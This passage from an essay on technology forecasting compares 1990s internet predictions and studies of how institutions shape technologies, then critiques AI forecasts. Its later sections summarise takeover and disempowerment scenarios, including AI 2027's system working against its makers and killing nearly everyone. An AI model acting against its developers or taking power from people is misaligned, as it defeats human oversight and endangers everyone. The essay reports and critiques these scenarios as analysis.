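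Evaluators were also sometimes lenient. Vogels and colleagues credit the strategist Louis Nauges with anticipating mobile connectivity well, although he had predicted that by 2020 most mobile networks would provide at least one gigabit per second, anywhere and at any time.

### Studies that measured effects

Researchers can learn more about the internet's effects by following people as they go online. In 1995 and 1996, Robert Kraut, Sara Kiesler and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave families in Pittsburgh a computer and an internet connection. Software recorded how much each person used the internet, and the researchers surveyed the families before they started and again in 1997. *Internet paradox*, published in 1998, reported that among 169 people in 73 households, those who used the internet more went on to talk less with their families, have smaller social circles, and feel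 lonelier and more depressed. The paradox was that they had used it mainly to communicate, which usually does people good. *The New York Times* ran the story on its front page under the headline "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace", but most of the changes were small, with the average local social circle shrinking from 24 people to 23.

The team surveyed the families again in February 1998. Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues (2001), in *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, found that most of the negative effects had disappeared. Heavier use was still associated with more stress, but no longer with loneliness or less family conversation. Depressive symptoms, which had risen with use in the first period, fell with it in the second.

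The team also followed more than 400 people who had recently bought a computer or a television, and tried to run this second study as an experiment. They offered free internet service to half of the households with new computers and gave the other half $225 instead. But within six months 84% of the households that took the money had gone online, which left no usable control group. The researchers had to compare heavier users with lighter ones, which makes it harder to separate cause from effect.

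In this group, heavier internet use was associated with more face-to-face contact, wider social circles and better mood, but also with more stress and less knowledge of Pittsburgh. *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002) describes a "rich get richer" pattern in which extraverts and people with plenty of support did better, while introverts who used the internet heavily became lonelier.

The first result may not have lasted because the internet changed, because the families did, or both. In 1995 few of the families' friends and relatives were online, so time on the internet was often time away from people they knew. By 1998 the number of Americans with access at home had more than quadrupled, and instant messaging and more useful websites had appeared. The families had also had two or three years to learn what the internet was good for. Following the same people can't separate these explanations.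 But the results for the newcomers of 1998 were much like those for the experienced families, and Kiesler and colleagues took this as a sign that the internet's own development mattered more. The comparison is only suggestive, because the original families included more teenagers, more minority households and more computer novices, and were unusually sociable to begin with.

If their explanation is right, the loneliness came from being among the first to connect, and it would have been a mistake to predict the internet's effects on people in general from it. The basic technology of email was the same in 1995 and 1998, but who else was using it and what companies offered had changed.

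Keith Hampton and Barry Wellman's study of "Netville", a suburb near Toronto where about two-thirds of residents had a fast, permanent connection, supports the same conclusion. Wellman reports that connected residents knew the names of three times as many neighbours as unconnected residents did, spoke with twice as many and visited one and a half times as many at home. The study covered only one suburb, and connected and unconnected households may have differed in other ways, but the results are hard to reconcile with the fear that the internet would keep people indoors talking to strangers. Wellman concluded in 2008 that neither Barlow's hopes for worldwide democracy nor Hightower's fears of isolation had come true.

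### Forecasts that were too low

Sceptics also made mistakes. In 1995 the astronomer Clifford Stoll, writing in *Newsweek*, mocked Negroponte's prediction that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet with the words "Uh, sure." New Statesman (2016) noted that *Newsweek* itself stopped printing 17 years later, although it has since resumed. Stoll complained that the network had no trustworthy way to send money and no salespeople. Both points were fair at the time, and they concerned the kind of institution that enthusiasts tended to forget. But he wrongly treated these gaps as permanent, when banks, card companies and retailers stood to make a great deal of money by filling them.

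Professional forecasters were also too cautious. Forrester Research, a consultancy, projected in 1995 that the internet would have 34.9 million users worldwide by 1998. The real number was above 100 million, according to a 1999 article by Evan Schwartz that Elon University has archived. Schwartz thought such low estimates had done harm, because they let companies believe they could put off planning what to do online.

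Ten years later Modis (2005), in *The end of the internet rush*, declared the boom over. Modis forecasts with the logistic, or S-shaped, curve, which describes growth that starts slowly, accelerates and then levels off at a ceiling. He put internet use at 68% of the population in the United States, 45% in Europe and 8% in the rest of the world, and saw it slowing everywhere. He predicted that significant growth outside the rich countries would have to wait "a couple of decades". American use later passed 90%. His larger error was about other countries, since more than half of the world's population was online by 2019.

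Like Modis, Horrigan (2005) saw a slowdown in *Broadband Adoption in the United States*. In May 2005, 53% of Americans with internet at home had a fast connection, up from 50% five months earlier, and Horrigan thought growth could slow further.

The method explains part of the error. In his section of *Forecasting* (2020), Modis warns that a fitted curve will flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows, so its ceiling is often too low. He advises forecasters to prefer the fit with the highest ceiling. But even a well-fitted curve rests on the assumption that the thing being measured stays the same. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's view that each technology levels off while its successor begins a new curve. Whether or not his larger theory is right, the internet followed a similar pattern. In 2005 most people reached it through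 a computer, so data from that year could not reflect the later spread of smartphones.

### Did forecasts of reach do better than forecasts of consequence?

It would be reasonable to expect forecasts of a technology's adoption to be more accurate than forecasts of its social effects. For a technology to reach people, somebody has to sell it and they have to buy it. For it to make them more tolerant or their government more responsive, many other things must also happen, and any of them may not.

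Forecasts of how many people would use the internet were not very accurate. Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, predicted in 1994 that there would be 300 million users by the end of the decade, while Negroponte guessed a billion by 2000. The usual estimates for 2000 are around 400 million, so Cerf was fairly close and Negroponte was more than twice too high. Forrester's forecast for 1998 was about a third of the actual number. Forecasters also disagreed about how many users there already were. A 1995 article in *The New York Times*, archived by Elon University, reported that the common estimate of 20 to 30 million might be many times too high and that the true number could be two or three million.

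Online spending was also hard to forecast. Alexandra Samuel recalls that in 2005 Forrester expected North American consumers to spend $329 billion online in 2010, and she compares this with an actual figure of $165 billion. Her comparison is probably too harsh, because $165 billion matches the official total for American online retail alone, while Forrester's forecast also included travel and auctions.

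Forecasts of reach include a number and a date, so we can tell when they are wrong, while most forecasts of consequence include neither. Forrester missed by a factor of three, but nobody can say whether the 81% were wrong about intelligence, let alone by how much. The evidence therefore supports the claim that forecasts of reach are easier to check, but it isn't strong enough to show that they are more accurate, particularly as the best-known failures come from lists of bad predictions (Schwartz's article was about the five worst).

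Researchers could run a better test with the Elon database. They would draw a random sample of predictions, sort them into those about reach and those about consequences before looking at any outcomes, and have several people grade the ones that are specific enough. Many would probably be too vague to grade, more of them about consequences than about reach.

### What the hopes for online democracy left out

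Forecasters very often expected the internet to revive democracy. A St. Louis newspaper reporter in Book and Frontani's collection wrote that fibre optics would soon give the average American more command of information than the president had, and that this would bring "a much higher level of participatory democracy". The reporter's reasoning goes from cable to information to participation and leaves out legislatures, parties and companies.

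Amsterdam's Digital City was a fair test of the idea. According to *The internet of history* (Curran, 2016), the city council sponsored it as a pilot in 1994, and it became a "virtual city" the following year with a foundation grant. It had squares for politics, film and music, each with its own online café. Thousands of people took part and voted online on a range of issues. So the technology could do what the enthusiasts had said, and for a while people used it. Then the novelty wore off, the organisers quarrelled, and the project failed to find long-term funding.

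The forecast depended on a public body continuing to pay after the pilot and a council being willing to act on the votes. Similarly, voting by cable television would have required a legislature willing to change the election law.

Private companies were taking over the provision of internet access. The American government lifted its ban on commercial use of the public internet in 1991 and privatised the network in 1995. Yet only one of the 244 predictions that Book and Frontani collected concerned internet service providers, the companies through which most Americans were going online by 2002. Few of the forecasters expected advertising to matter much. Esther Dyson, an investor and technology writer, was an exception, and predicted that free content would advertise paid services. A company that earns its money from advertising needs visitors to stay and come back. It may host political argument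 if that keeps them there, but it has no particular stake in whether the argument informs anyone's vote.

Many forecasters also thought that governments would be unable to control the internet. Barlow said that censoring it was technically impossible, and the MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos pointed out that people in China and Iraq were talking to Americans without their governments' knowledge. But Vogels and colleagues cite figures of 213 documented internet shutdowns in 33 countries in 2019. A government can usually shut down the internet by ordering the companies that run the networks to do it, because they need its permission to operate. Stewart Baker, who also appears in Book and Frontani's collection, had considered what governments would want, which Barlow and Dertouzos had not. He predicted that foreign governments would "search quite unapologetically" for ways to control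 the internet once they understood its power.

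## Does the same technology have different effects in different institutions?

Researchers cannot observe what effects the internet would have had in the 1990s under different telephone companies, investors and legislatures. Smaller technologies allow a better test, because a researcher can compare two hospitals that bought the same machine, or two offices that installed the same program, and see whether the outcome varies with the institution. One pair of sites with different outcomes refutes the claim that the technology was sufficient to produce the outcome, but not the weaker claim that it was a key factor.

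### CT scanners in two hospitals

*Technology as an occasion for structuring*, by the organisational sociologist Stephen Barley (1986; reprinted in Johnson, Langley and colleagues, 2010), is the best-known comparison. Two community hospitals in Massachusetts, which Barley called Urban and Suburban, had bought identical CT scanners, which use X-rays to make cross-sectional images of the body. Barley began observing both radiology departments before the scanners came into use in 1982 and continued for about a year. He recorded how the radiologists, who interpret the images, dealt with the technologists, who run the machines.

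Before CT arrived, the two departments divided the work in much the same way. Radiologists gave the orders and could usually do the technologists' job too. CT upset this arrangement because its controls and images were new to many of the radiologists. Suburban had hired technologists with CT experience, so its radiologists ended up asking questions of people they were supposed to direct. After some embarrassing exchanges, they largely withdrew from the scanner room and left routine decisions to the technologists. At Urban, the technologists were the ones new to CT. Radiologists instructed them, overruled them and sometimes took over the controls, and the technologists learnt to wait for orders. Urban's radiologists later gave up some decisions too, but kept far more than Suburban's did.

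Barley explained the difference through what he called "scripts", recurring patterns of conversation that gradually settle into roles. The case is weaker evidence that institutions shape a technology's effects than it may appear, because the hospitals were the same kind of institution, with similar professions and formal ranks. They diverged largely because expertise was distributed differently among their staff in the first weeks. A forecaster who knew all about community hospitals but nothing about these two hospitals' recent hiring would have predicted the same result for both.

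The departments also changed in the same direction, since technologists gained some control in both. Barley had observed both departments before the scanners arrived, so this shared change is reasonable evidence that the scanner had an effect of its own, although another machine that senior staff didn't understand might have had the same effect.

### Lotus Notes in a consulting firm

Lotus Notes was an early example of groupware, software for people who work together. It combined email with shared databases and discussions. The chief information officer of a large consulting firm tried it for a few days in the late 1980s, decided it could revolutionise how consultants shared their expertise, and bought it for everyone. He planned to "blast Notes through our organization as quickly as possible", without a pilot. He assumed that people given a compelling technology would drift into new ways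 of working.

Orlikowski (1992), in *Learning from Notes*, studied one large office of the firm, which she called Alpha. She conducted 91 interviews between February and June 1991, starting before Notes was installed, and also observed meetings and training classes. Staff took up email quickly and enthusiastically. They generally did not use Notes to share expertise, although the firm had bought it for that purpose.

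Part of the trouble was that they didn't know what Notes was. Some had learnt of the purchase from the *Wall Street Journal*, and one wondered whether Notes was a new version of Lotus's spreadsheet, 1-2-3. The classes lasted at most four hours and taught functions such as editing and email, much as a word-processing class would.

But consultants also had good reasons to avoid sharing. The firm judged them on the hours they charged to clients, and they could not easily charge anyone for time spent learning Notes. The firm promoted a few consultants and expected the rest to leave, so special knowledge helped them get ahead of colleagues. One told Orlikowski that anyone who put all their information into a Notes database would lose power. Others feared they would be blamed if a colleague in another city relied on something they had written and it was wrong. The firm had no rules on who was responsible.

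The most useful comparison is inside Alpha. The technologists who supported Notes had no billable hours and no race for promotion, and they did use it to exchange solutions to technical problems. They worked for the same firm and had the same software as the consultants, so Orlikowski could rule out many differences that would complicate a comparison of two firms. But she could not entirely separate the effect of incentives from that of understanding, because the technologists also knew much better what Notes was for. The principals, Alpha's most senior consultants, provide a little evidence that incentives mattered. They had already won their promotions and were less afraid of sharing, though they too worried about confidential data.

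Orlikowski warned that she had seen only the first months in one office and that habits might change. Vandenbosch and Ginzberg (1996), in *Lotus Notes and Collaboration*, studied Notes among the professional staff of a second firm, a large American insurance company. They found that almost everyone was pleased with it, but found no evidence that people collaborated more. If Notes failed to increase collaboration in both places, perhaps it rarely does so anywhere, whatever the incentives. That would still refute the chief information officer's prediction, but it would not show that Alpha's promotion system was the cause. To show that, researchers would need to find a firm that rewarded sharing and where staff shared more after adopting Notes.

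### Risk scores in court and clicks in the newsroom

Consultants at Alpha could neglect Notes with few consequences, and judges face even fewer if they neglect a piece of software. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The score estimates how likely the person is to miss a court date or commit another offence. Supporters of such tools hoped judges would see how many defendants were low-risk and jail fewer of them.

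Megan Stevenson, a law professor then at George Mason University, tested this in 2018 with records of more than a million criminal cases, comparing decisions before and after the law. Judges considerably changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants they released rose only slightly. The Intercept (2020) reports that the effect was greater for defendants the tool rated low or moderate risk, and that more than half of the initial gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson said that judges "were going back to their prior ways". Nobody supervised how they used the scores, and they faced no penalty for ignoring them.

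The Kentucky comparison is over time, so other changes could have affected the results. The state replaced the scoring tool in 2013. The 2011 law also made release without money bail the normal course for low- and moderate-risk defendants, and some of the early effect may have come from that instruction rather than from the score. But judges received scores throughout the period, so the availability of scores cannot explain why their influence faded.

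Studies of other courts suggest that Kentucky's judges were not unusual. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored the recommendations of a sentencing tool introduced in 2020. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, reports that they invoked scores selectively and connects this to their worries about the scores' legitimacy. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared Kentucky with Virginia and concluded that the effects of such tools depend crucially on how judges use them. None of these studies includes a court that required its judges to follow the score, so we can't say how much effect the tools might have in an institution that enforced their use.

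The sociologist Angèle Christin studied courts and online newsrooms and, according to Stanford News (2017), found a gap in both between how people were meant to use algorithms and how they did. "Technology changes things, but perhaps not always as much as we think," she said. Her study often appears alongside Barley's, but Christin did not hold the technology fixed, since a program that counts a newspaper's readers has little in common with one that predicts whether a defendant will return to court. The similar gap in two very different institutions suggests that many kinds of professionals keep using their own judgement after their workplaces adopt software.

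Her 2020 book, *Metrics at Work*, comes closer to a controlled comparison. She followed how one French and one American news site used audience-measuring software. In a review titled *Le public et ses algorithmes*, Bastin (2021) notes that the French staff seemed more sensitive to clicks than the Americans. Someone who thinks of American journalism as more commercial would have expected the opposite. With only one site in each country, though, the difference might come from the two newsrooms rather than the countries.

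### One AI model in two organisations

A recent trial in Wisconsin improves on these designs because the researchers also checked whether the technology worked equally well for both organizations using it. With rare exceptions, the state bars large livestock farms from spreading liquid manure in February and March, when it easily runs off frozen ground into streams and wells. Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection*, used an image-recognition model to find manure in satellite pictures of snowy fields. In February and March 2023 they ran it simultaneously for the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources, which enforces the rule, and the Environmental Law and Policy Center, an advocacy group.

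The department's staff screened the detections at their desks and investigated the most likely ones. The advocacy group recruited 15 local people, who drove about 4,300 miles to look at fields from public roads.

| | State department | Advocacy group |
|---|---|---|
| Detections received | 533 | 536 |
| Followed up in the field | 123 | 383 |
| Manure confirmed | 64 | 93 |

The totals differ partly because the organisations selected sites differently. Each organisation confirmed about 35% of its detections with confidence scores above 0.8, the model's highest range. They disagreed about whether this was useful. The department was looking for violations, and only 11 of its 64 confirmed cases were clear violations. In the others, the manure came from farms too small for the rule to cover, or the farmer reported having spread it before 1 February. The researchers checked 27 reports of early spreading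 against older satellite images and could confirm at least 18.

Department staff doubted that the model was worth adding to their routine, even though public complaints normally turned up only one or two violations a year. The advocacy group wanted to continue because manure pollutes a stream whatever the size of the farm, and a record of legal spreading could help it argue for a stricter law. The department had a statute to enforce and regarded most of the confirmed detections as irrelevant, but the group saw them as evidence because it was free to campaign against the statute's gaps.

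This trial has weaknesses too. Rothbacher and colleagues compared opinions of the tool's usefulness but did not measure whether either organisation reduced pollution. The advocacy group had helped develop the model and may have been inclined to like it. The two organisations investigated only five of the same detections in the field, and agreed on four of them. The winter also had unusually little snow.

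The model was also specialised, unlike the general AI assistants that most offices now use. Evidence on general assistants is more limited. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) describes differences among eleven teams in one software organisation, but it relies on self-reports and does not measure how the tools affected the teams' work. It also cites a 2023 study of 5,172 customer-support agents by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that an AI assistant's effect on productivity varied with each agent's experience and skill. Comparisons between organisations can therefore mislead, since two firms could get different results from the same assistant simply because one employs more beginners.

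### What the comparisons can and cannot establish

Together, these studies are strong evidence that a technology alone does not determine its social effects. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that regulation, staffing limits and the biases of human decision-makers can all alter the results of an automated decision system, even when the system stays the same.

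A comparison of institutions that use the same technology can't show that the institution matters more than the technology. Suppose that technologists in two hospitals make none of the decisions before each hospital gets a scanner, and that afterwards they make 60% in one and 20% in the other. The scanner alone can't explain the gap of 40 percentage points, because both hospitals have one, but it may well explain the 20-point increase they share. A researcher who arrived after the scanners would see only the gap and would probably focus on the institutions. To find the shared increase, researchers need observations from before the technology came, as Barley and Megan Stevenson had, or from similar sites that never adopted it.

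Several effects were the same across sites. Technologists gained ground in both of Barley's hospitals. At Alpha, email spread even among people who wouldn't share their expertise, and almost everyone had access to networked computers and printers after the installation. The Wisconsin model found manure about equally well for both organisations, and no one could have searched the 40,995 images by hand. Most of these constant effects are close to what the device does, such as carrying a message or finding a brown patch on snow. Effects on promotion, enforcement or the number of people in jail require more people to act, and these effects depended more on the institution. There are too few cases to make this a rule, but a forecaster could sensibly start by assuming it.

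It's also not always clear that the institutions had the same technology. Email came built into Notes, but each customer had to build its own discussion forums and some of its database tools. Alpha's technologists mostly built applications that automated what consultants already did, so the firm had shaped the product before the consultants used it. Strong social constructivists, who hold that a technology has no fixed properties apart from the way groups interpret it, would say that two institutions never have the same technology. If they were right, no comparison could hold a technology fixed, so Barley's result counts against determinism only if two identical scanners have something in common, as mild constructivists accept.

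The studies also covered few sites. Two hospitals that differ are enough to refute the claim that a technology has the same effects everywhere, but a forecaster wants to know how often hospitals differ and by how much. Researchers tend to choose sites where they expect a contrast, and a study of ten departments that all changed in the same way would have attracted less attention. Most of the studies were also short. A year's observation of two departments cannot show whether hospitals would copy the better arrangement over twenty years, or whether local differences disappear at the scale of an economy, as some writers argue.

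### Winner's objection

Langdon Winner thought that the opponents of determinism had a larger blind spot. In his earlier essay on artefacts, he had described attention to the social origins of technology as a needed corrective, but by 1993 he was complaining that it had displaced everything else. The online research archive STS Infrastructures reproduces passages from his article of that year, *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*. Winner argued that social constructivists could explain why one design won out over its rivals, but almost entirely ignored what its adoption meant for people's sense of self, communities, everyday life and the distribution of power. He also objected that they studied the groups that helped shape a design and overlooked those that merely had to live with it.

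Winner was criticizing histories of invention, and his main charge does not fit the comparisons here. Barley, Orlikowski and Megan Stevenson all began after the design was finished and asked what followed. But the consequences they studied are mostly local. Barley examined who gives orders in a scanner room and left open what CT did for patients or for the cost of medicine. Of the three, only Stevenson followed what happened to defendants, who had no say in the technology.

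*Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, a constructivist reply to Winner, argued that most of his criticisms concern the scope of constructivist research, not its method. Constructivists had set out to explain technical change, and they could do that without tracing every effect. This is a fair defence of a historian, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what a technology will do. Eduard Aibar's reply, *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, conceded that most constructivists had not focused on the evaluative questions. But Aibar thought their concepts could cover excluded groups, because a researcher can study the aims and assumptions of people who lost an argument over a design as well as those of the winners.

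Wiebe Bijker, a founder of the approach, conceded the most to Winner. He accepted that technologies have social impacts, which he defined as changes in a group's knowledge, goals and practices once it has settled on what a technology is. He wrote that after enough people have invested in that shared understanding, the technology becomes "obdurate" and may appear to determine social development. If Bijker is right, studies of a technology's first few months will tend to underestimate its later power, because that is when institutions have the most influence over it. Orlikowski similarly considered the period just after Notes was installed a brief chance to see how people think about a technology before using it becomes a habit. But a technology's influence does not always grow with time. Kentucky's risk scores had more influence in their first years than later, probably because judges could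 disregard them without changing anything else.

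## Which forecasts of AI's social effects leave institutions out?

Today's AI systems are too new for anyone to compare two hospitals, or two countries, ten years after adopting them. Anyone who wants to know what these systems will have done by 2035 must rely on forecasts, which may repeat the 1990s mistake of leaving institutions out. A reader can check each forecast for this mistake by asking what effect the forecaster expects and by when, who must fund the change and deploy the technology, who could stop it, and what happens if they do.

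A capability-only forecast predicts a social effect from what a technology can do and does not specify any institution that must act for the effect to occur. A forecaster may claim that nobody could stop the effect if they give a reason. The most informative kind of forecast is conditional, with a separate probability for each course of action that institutions might take.

### Transformationalists and skeptics

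Fisher and Severini divide people who debate AI's future into two camps. Transformationalists expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across many tasks, to arrive soon and change society profoundly. Strong transformationalists think this is inevitable, and weak ones think it likely. The camp includes both people who expect AI to cure every disease and people who expect it to kill everyone. Skeptics doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Weak skeptics, like transformationalists, predict the long-term course of technology, but they expect slower growth. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think that nobody can usefully predict so far ahead.

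Fisher and Severini think the camps disagree less about AI than about history. They differ on whether anything non-biological can be intelligent, how much history a forecaster may reason from, and whether innovation tends to speed up, hold steady or slow down. Kurzweil thinks progress has been accelerating since the Big Bang, while a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity was halving about every 13 years. Both extrapolate from the past, and it's impossible to tell from the data which period is the right guide to the next thirty years.

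That is persuasive about the pace of innovation. Whether a machine can truly be intelligent matters less to a forecaster than Fisher and Severini suggest, because a machine that does a lawyer's work affects lawyers whether or not it is intelligent. None of these disagreements is about institutions. A forecaster could settle all of them and still not know who would pay for AI, use it or forbid it. Some skeptics leave institutions out too. Modis predicted a slowdown in the growth of internet use by fitting a curve to the number of users, a method that takes no more account of companies and governments than Kurzweil's does.

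Kurzweil is the clearest example of a strong transformationalist. He argues that progress as a whole grows exponentially, which he calls the "Law of Accelerating Returns". Unlike many forecasters, he gives a date: he predicts that human and artificial intelligence will merge in the mid-2040s, and that intelligence will eventually spread through the universe. In 2001 he called the merger our "destiny". But Fisher and Severini's account of his argument mentions nobody who would have to pay for the merger, approve it or agree to undergo it.

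A merger of people and machines would require the consent of regulators, doctors and patients, and the price of computing is no evidence of what they would decide. Kurzweil could answer that he doesn't need to name anyone, because an insurer can predict roughly how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones. He has also pointed out that computing power per dollar kept growing through the Depression and two world wars. This is a reasonable argument about computers, but not about whether people would consent to a merger.

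Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, is harder to classify. Fisher and Severini find that *The Coming Wave* (2023) explains exponential growth in two ways, sometimes as a property of technology itself and sometimes as a result of demand, falling costs and the incentives of inventors and chief executives. A new law or a change in the market can alter those incentives, so they don't show that the wave is inevitable. Suleyman seems to partly accept this, since he ends the book with ten steps for containing the technology, including audits and international agreements.

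Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, had already included competition in his argument in 1993. He thought that people would do anything to be first to build superintelligent machines, because the gains would be so large. The essay "The future of AI is already written" (2025) defends determinism openly. Most of the influential forecasters today are closer to Vinge than to Kurzweil, because they predict that organisations will act and explain why.

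### Scenarios in which organisations act

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a detailed story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose systems take over AI research and rapidly improve themselves during 2027. Companies and governments make decisions throughout. Investors pay for data centres, China steals a model and pools its laboratories' resources, and the American government draws closer to OpenBrain. Late in 2027, evidence emerges that the newest system may be working against its makers, and a small committee must decide whether to keep using it. The story has two endings. In one, the committee carries on, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows down, engineers build a safer system, and humanity survives, but a few people hold enormous power.

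Kokotajlo and his co-authors say who could stop the process and what would happen if they did, but not how likely each decision is. They are much less thorough about institutions outside the race between the United States and China. In their scenario, a large protest in Washington changes little, and after superintelligence arrives, robot factories multiply rapidly in special economic zones where ordinary rules do not slow them down. Courts, insurers and most employers hardly appear.

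Kokotajlo's own record is a reason for caution about this part of the story. In 2021 he wrote an essay called "What 2026 looks like". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but report that those about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction. They disagree strongly with *AI 2027*, so they are not neutral judges, but they add that Kokotajlo conceded the point. This is only one forecaster's record, but it fits what a reader of the 1990s forecasts might have expected.

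*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower disaster in which no AI system has to rebel. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well at present, partly because people steer them by voting, buying and striking, and partly because these systems need human labour and cooperation. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always been there. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has to care whether they are educated and employed. One that lived on taxes from AI companies' profits would have less reason to, much as governments with large oil revenues can ignore their citizens today. Governments also depend on police and soldiers who can refuse orders, which automated forces might not do.

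Competition drives the change. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that lets AI decide, and a state that holds back falls behind its rivals. Remedies can also backfire. If a government taxes AI companies to support unemployed citizens, it gains economic power over people who no longer have any over it.

Kulveit and colleagues say more about institutions than most forecasters do. They explain why investors would fund AI, why firms and governments would deploy it, and what might hold them back. They give no date or probability of their own, but they quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result.

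Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, nevertheless calls their scenario technologically deterministic, along with a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms accumulate until society collapses. He mainly objects that both scenarios include only positive feedback, where reactions to a change strengthen it, and no negative feedback, where reactions weaken it. He writes that they therefore depict a society that slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition".

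He expects people to organise. People whose jobs and investments depend on AI might form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", and people who have lost work or autonomy might form a movement against them. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, the labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America, whose members demanded rules on AI in 2023. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's Communist Party can control deployment more tightly, so he doubts that disempowerment would be global.

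His charge about feedback is too strong. Kulveit and colleagues describe a good deal of negative feedback, including boycotts, strikes, elections, coups and revolutions. They also point out that harmful ideologies have tended to disappear along with the communities that held them. They argue that AI would weaken these checks. To the objection that states, markets and cultures might restrain one another, they reply with cases in which one helped to corrupt another, such as the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence policy and public opinion.

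Jedlička has a better case about organised opposition. When Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, they mostly consider a state that already has AI advanced enough to predict and suppress it. But people would presumably notice mass unemployment before then, while they still had votes and employers still needed many of them. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would see what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and reply "Not necessarily", because companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion. This is a reason to think opposition could fail, but it doesn't show that it would.

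But Jedlička's history doesn't show that they would lose. By his own account, the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, and the machines spread anyway. He also accepts that the gradual scenario might unfold for a long time before unrest interrupted it. Neither side estimates how strong the opposition would be, although their disagreement depends on it.

It is also unclear whether "technological determinism" is the right name for the fault. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the pressure comes from rivalry between firms and between states, and Kulveit and colleagues think that people can still intervene. They cite the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who argued in 2015 that economic and military competition can constrain the overall outcome even when everyone is free to behave differently for a while. This could be called weak determinism, but institutions determine the outcome.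 Castells's claims about the logic of networks raise a similar difficulty.

Jedlička adds that the expectation of AGI could cause upheaval before any such system exists, which he calls a "social singularity". People who act on a forecast can make it more or less likely to come true, an effect known as performativity. Fisher and Severini think that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. A convincing warning might instead lead voters to restrict AI. If humanity is still in charge in 2050, it may therefore be hard to tell whether Kulveit and colleagues reasoned badly or people acted on their warning.

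### Institutions as a brake

Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to slow AI's effects. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they explicitly reject technological determinism and predict that transformative effects will take decades. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control and expect it to spread much as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor.

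*AI as Normal Technology* divides technological change into stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns these into products, such as a code editor with an AI assistant. Diffusion starts with early adoption, when individuals begin to use the products, for example to make simple apps, and continues with adaptation, when organisations, laws and habits change to suit the technology. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products, since tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention does not by itself make a hospital or a ministry reorganise any sooner. American air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

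Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on use is more mixed than they suggest. Their 2025 guide reports that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. But it also reports that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The barrier was having to pick the model from a menu, and OpenAI removed it with one release. The guide's medical example supports their argument better. In a survey by the American Medical Association, 11% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2023, and 12% did in 2024. AI companies cannot repeal the malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation that discourage careless use.

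Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that deployment will take "decades" also doesn't follow from their thesis. They argue that AI's benefits and harms occur when somebody deploys it, which gives people many chances to influence those effects. They call this "almost tautological", and most readers will probably accept it, but it would be true whether deployment took two years or forty. To support their prediction, they need evidence about how fast particular organisations will change, and they have promised more work on this.

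They have adjusted their view of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and so speeds up its own progress. In the guide they wrote that their framework would hold even then, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, though they conceded in a footnote that self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) described the framework as correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, but still denied that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work. By November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were including the measurement of self-improvement in a new research organisation's programme. They report that AI has progressed rapidly on tasks whose success is easy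 to check, but that expert reviewers clearly rejected the open-ended research papers written by leading AI agents.

Many people think that AI isn't normal at all. *ai is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that although AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI resembles earlier technologies. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) argues that people are taking up generative AI in the most ordinary way imaginable, which is compatible with these objections because a very unusual technology can have ordinary early users. Audrey Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, objects instead to the rhetoric of the word "normal".

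In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) thinks the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, and do it better. If it will, theahura writes, it is "almost tautological" that no jobs will be left. But that conclusion is not a tautology, because it also requires employers to buy the systems, the law to let machines hold the jobs, and customers to accept them.

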